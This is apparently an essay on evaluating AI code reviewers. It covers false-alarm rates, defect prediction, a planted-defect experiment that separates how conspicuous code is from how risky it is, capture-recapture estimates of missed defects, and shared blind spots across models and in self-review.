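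Detection rates depend heavily on which findings count. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had models check short Python functions that had passed their visible tests, though some failed hidden ones. Dong first counted only findings that the reviewing model considered serious enough to block the code. Over eight readings, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 30.0% of the faulty functions and 16.0% of the correct ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 3.6% and 3.3%. When Dong counted every finding from the same reviews, Sonnet flagged more of the faulty functions than Terra (59.1% against 34.5%), but also more of the correct ones (34.0% against 19.3%). A detection rate in the formula is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate from the same reviews.

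### Where risk estimates come from

Most defects tend to occur in a small number of modules. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) reports this pattern in two releases of a large commercial system, and *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* reports it in three telecommunications projects.

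Defect prediction uses such patterns to rank code before anyone has found the faults in it. In *Predicting the location and number of faults in large software systems*, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2005) fitted a regression that uses each file's current code, past faults and change history to predict how many faults it will have in the next release. In two large industrial systems, the 20% of files with the highest predictions contained 83% of the faults on average. That is about 20 times as many faults per file as in the rest of the system, though part of the difference probably comes from file size.

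Such a ranking helps a reviewer decide where to look, but it does not give the probability that a particular pull request introduces a defect. Another common predictor is code churn, meaning how much and how recently code has changed. Everything in a diff has just changed, so churn can distinguish regions of the diff only by the size of each edit and the files' earlier history.

Models that score whole changes come closer to what a reviewer needs. *An Exploration Of Challenges Limiting Pragmatic Software Defect Prediction* (2012) describes one that predicts risky changes before they enter the code base. However, this model can count a change as risky because it might delay a release, even if it introduces no defect.

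All models trained on past bug reports have a circularity problem, because the reports record only the defects that people found. Suppose a billing module and a login module have ten defects each, and reviewers find eight in billing and two in login. A model trained on these records would rate billing four times as risky as login. If reviewers then spend more time on billing, they will find even more of its defects, and the next set of records will make the gap look wider. The same problem can distort an evaluation of an AI reviewer. If the reviewer's own findings went into the bug records, its scrutiny will seem to match the risk estimated from those records.

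Failures in production depend less on where reviewers looked, but they may follow a different pattern from the faults found earlier. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* reports that in Fenton and Ohlsson's data, almost all the faults found in testing were in modules that later had almost no faults in operation. Testers may have already removed the faults from the modules they tested hardest. But Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, report that in both replications the same modules tended to be fault-prone before and after release. A team would have to check its own history to know which pattern applies.

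Fault counts also don't measure how much harm each fault does. The same account of Fenton and Ohlsson's results cites Adams's 1984 finding that a small proportion of hidden faults caused most failures in operation. People who know the system usually have to estimate the harm, as they do when they rank use cases for usage-based reading. Cruder signs of potential harm include whether the code handles money or private data, how many people depend on it, and whether the team could undo the damage.

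### An experiment that separates salience from risk

Benchmarks of real bugs can't fully separate salience from risk, because severe bugs may also be easier to see. An experimenter can separate them by planting the same defect in places that differ only in how much they stand out and how much harm the defect could do there. For example:

```python
def is_current(plan, today):
    return plan.ends <= today
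```

This function should return `True` for plans that have not yet ended, so `<=` should be `>=`. The calling code could use the answer to choose the colour of a banner in a low-risk version, and to decide who can open medical records in a high-risk version. The experimenter could make the function conspicuous with odd variable names and a long comment about the file's history, but the comment must not hint at the fault.

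The experiment could work as follows:

1. Write a pull request with four small functions in separate files. Make one plain and low-risk, one conspicuous and low-risk, one plain and high-risk, and one conspicuous and high-risk.
2. Make five copies. Four have a defect in a different function each, and the fifth has none.
3. Repeat this with the roles rotated, so that each function takes every role, and shuffle the order of the files.
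4. Have the AI reviewer examine each copy, with instructions to report everything it suspects. Count a defect as found only if a finding explains it.
5. Record which functions and calling code the reviewer opened or tested.

Each pull request yields 20 versions, so 50 pull requests would need 1,000 reviews. At GitHub's estimate of five cents to five dollars per review, that would cost between $50 and $5,000.

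The experimenter could then fit this regression to the 800 reviews that contain a defect:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_S S + \beta_R R + \beta_{SR} S R + u_j$$

$P$ is the probability that the reviewer finds the defect. $S$ is 1 if the faulty function is conspicuous and 0 if it is plain, and $R$ is 1 if the function is high-risk and 0 if it is low-risk. The term $u_j$ accounts for differences in how hard the defects are to find. The table gives made-up detection rates to show what each hypothesis predicts.

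| Scrutiny follows | Plain, low risk | Conspicuous, low risk | Plain, high risk | Conspicuous, high risk | Coefficients above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% | $\beta_S$ |
| Risk | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% | $\beta_R$ |
| Both | 40% | 60% | 60% | 77% | $\beta_S$ and $\beta_R$ |
| Risk, but only in conspicuous code | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% | $\beta_{SR}$ |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |

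The column for plain, high-risk code is the most informative, and the earlier login bug belongs there. With 400 defects at each level of risk, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, if the reviews were independent. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about four times as many defects.

A higher detection rate in high-risk code wouldn't prove that the reviewer looked harder there, because the bug may be easier to understand when it concerns medical records. To check this, the experimenter could show the reviewer only the function and its calling code and ask for any bugs. If the bug is no easier to find in the high-risk versions, closer scrutiny becomes a more likely explanation. The clean copies also help because they contain no defect to attract the reviewer's attention. If it still reads and tests the high-risk functions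 more, the risk is probably why.

This design varies risk only by changing how much harm a defect would cause. To vary the likelihood of a defect, the experimenter could keep the calling code the same and change the project's history so that some files appear to have needed many recent fixes.

The clean copies also need checking. In one of Dong's experiments, a model flagged 12 of 74 scientific reports that were supposed to be sound. Dong read the flags and judged that 8 identified real mistakes in how the reports had been constructed. If nobody had read the flags, all 12 would have counted as false alarms.

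### Whether seeded defects resemble real ones

Mills proposed in 1972 to measure detection by planting defects in a program before testing, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to him. If testers find 80% of the planted defects and 20 real ones, the program probably had about 25 real defects to begin with.

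This estimate works only if planted and real defects are equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find. If the testers found 80% of the planted defects but only 20, or half, of the real ones, the program had 40 real defects, not the estimated 25.

Easy defects are a smaller problem for the experiment on salience and risk. They would inflate every detection rate and so understate the escaped harm, but the comparison between plain and conspicuous code could still be sound. The comparison would fail if the reviewer found nearly every defect, because both detection rates would be too close to 100% to show a difference.

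The kind of defect may matter more. The easiest bugs to plant are small local changes, such as a reversed comparison, while many real bugs involve missing code or several files. A reviewer might give a risky function extra scrutiny and still never open the unchanged file needed to see what is wrong with it.

One remedy is to reinsert real defects. Briand and colleagues analysed requirements documents containing defects that people had made while writing them or found in later phases of development. SecPRBench goes further by using developers' original changes, which are better for estimating how often a reviewer misses defects. But an experimenter can't choose how conspicuous or dangerous each original change is, so planted defects are better for finding out why reviewers miss them.

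### Estimating how many defects remain

Planted defects aren't the only way to estimate how many real ones a review missed. Another way uses the overlap between two independent reviews. If one reviewer finds $n_1$ defects, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The second reviewer found a share $m/n_1$ of the defects the first reviewer found. If the second reviewer also found that share of all the defects, dividing $n_2$ by it gives the total. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, then see how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

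Briand and colleagues report that Basin applied capture-recapture to two software testers in 1973, and that Eick and colleagues first used it for inspections two decades later. The aim was to help a team decide whether to inspect a document again. If two reviewers list nearly the same defects, the estimated number of remaining defects is small.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on NASA developers' reviews of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough to be useful. The version they recommend allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but its typical estimate was still 27% too low with three inspectors.

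The main problem is that the simple formula assumes all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 40 easy defects, which each reviewer finds 70% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Found by each reviewer | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Found by both | 19.6 | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Found by neither | 3.6 | 16.2 | 19.8 |

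The formula gives a total of $30 \times 30 / 19.8$, or about 45 defects. The reviewers have found about 40 different defects between them, so the formula implies that about 5 remain, but the true number is about 20. The two lists overlap heavily because both consist mostly of easy defects. Most of the remaining defects are hard ones, which have almost no effect on the estimate.

The version that Briand and colleagues recommend, called the jackknife, estimates the remainder from the defects that only one reviewer found. In its simplest form,

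$$\hat N = D + \frac{k-1}{k} f_1$$

where $k$ is the number of reviewers, $D$ is the number of different defects they found, and $f_1$ is the number that only one of them found. In this example it suggests that about 10 defects remain, which is better but still only half the true number. With four such reviewers, it suggests about 7 when about 13 remain.

If someone could sort the defects into easy and hard beforehand, estimating each group separately would be accurate on average, but there would be too little data on the hard ones. In 82% of cases, the two reviewers would find none of the same hard defects, and the formula would divide by zero. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) instead proposes correcting the estimates with a factor based on past experience. That helps only if the team eventually learned how many defects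 its past reviews had missed.

### Misses that models share

Four AI reviewers are easy to run, but they may all miss the same defects. The next table applies the two-reviewer formula to published counts from tests where the researchers knew the number of defects.

The first row comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which used 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. The next two use Yang and colleagues' published counts for SecPRBench. The last comes from Dong's experiment on tables of scientific data with planted faults, in which the validator was a program that applied fixed rules.

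| Reviewers | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | True total | Estimated misses | True misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 56 and 64 | 35 | 102 | 150 | 17 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | 148 and 202 | 144 | 208 | 265 | 2 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in two harnesses | 192 and 212 | 181 | 225 | 260 | 2 | 37 |
| Validator and GPT-5.6 Terra | 92 and 65 | 45 | 133 | 140 | 21 | 28 |

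The formula fails badly for related models. GPT-6 Sol found nearly everything that GPT-5.6 Sol found, so a team that trusted the estimate would think only two flaws remained when there were 59. The estimate is much closer for the validator and Terra, which tended to catch different faults. Terra caught some mixed units and swapped columns that the validator missed, but it caught no duplicated rows. Pairing a model with an automated check may therefore give a better estimate of the remaining flaws than pairing it with a similar model, although this is only one experiment on small data tables.

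Using a different model for the second review helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings, while a review by Opus and one by a different model shared 37% to 46%. One Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Opus reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so much of the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

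Two models can miss the same defect because it is hard for any reviewer to find or because the models are alike. Yang and colleagues could not tell which explains the 23 SecPRBench flaws that all eight models missed. They add that the judge may have been wrong or the grading criteria too strict.

Dong's results suggest another reason. Of the 110 faulty Python functions, 32 were never flagged by any of the six groups of models across forty readings. Two models then rated each function's description and agreed that 25 of those 32 descriptions left unclear what the hidden tests required, so looking harder would not have helped. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because 43 of the 68 functions that both raters put in this category were flagged in at least one reading. No person checked the ratings, and some of those flags may have been for the wrong reason.

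*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer outside code review too, and that more accurate models do so more often. As models improve, AI reviewers could therefore overlap more in the problems they still miss. However, some of the agreement could come from errors in the answer key, since accurate models would agree on a correct answer that the benchmark marks as wrong.

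In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Cursor's early version of Bugbot also used a vote, which had a similar weakness.

A case study from one company seems to support a more optimistic view. In *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, Stone (2026) examined 18 reviews in which two to four models checked the same work. Of the 154 confirmed defects, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model. Stone concludes that models from different companies make up for one another's misses.

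This is weak evidence, because the list of confirmed defects came almost entirely from the models' own findings. A defect that every model missed would not be on it, so the study can't measure shared misses. One of the reviewers, a Claude model, also helped draft the list. Stone reports that average coverage rose from 33.6% with one company's models to 57.1% with two, but not every company's models reviewed every piece of work, so part of the increase comes from work that the first company's models never reviewed.

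### When one model writes and reviews the code

Shared misses could be especially harmful when the same model writes and reviews the code, because the misunderstanding that caused a bug could also keep the model from noticing it. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* compared Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as reviewers of material written entirely by Opus. With the same prompt, Opus in a fresh session scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (an F1 of 40.7% against 29.8%) but lower on tutorials (24.5% against 40.7%). The experiment can't show whether models overlook their own mistakes, because Opus had planted the errors deliberately in separate sessions rather than making them while writing.

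*Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review their own code for security, using 89 programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable (78.7%), so they can often see a flaw in code they wrote. But the prompt told them what kind of problem to look for, and the figure doesn't show whether a different model would have caught more.

Self-review may also help less when the writer has already checked its work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that reviewing its own draft helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had spent 86 seconds on each task and GPT-5.5 only 39, so Opus may have already fixed the errors it could recognise. The remaining errors would then mostly be ones it could not recognise, and another model would have a better chance of finding them.

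Dong's results on scientific code look like stronger evidence against self-review, but they may have other explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, and its recall when reviewing them was 46.9 points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's. Haiku also flagged fewer of the correct programs (18.0%, compared with Terra's 36.0%), so it may have had a higher threshold for flagging any program. Terra may also be the better reviewer of any code.

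A fairer test would have two models each write programs and then review both sets, without planting any errors. A model that is simply a weaker reviewer would do worse on both sets. If models have blind spots for their own mistakes, each would do relatively worse on the programs it wrote.
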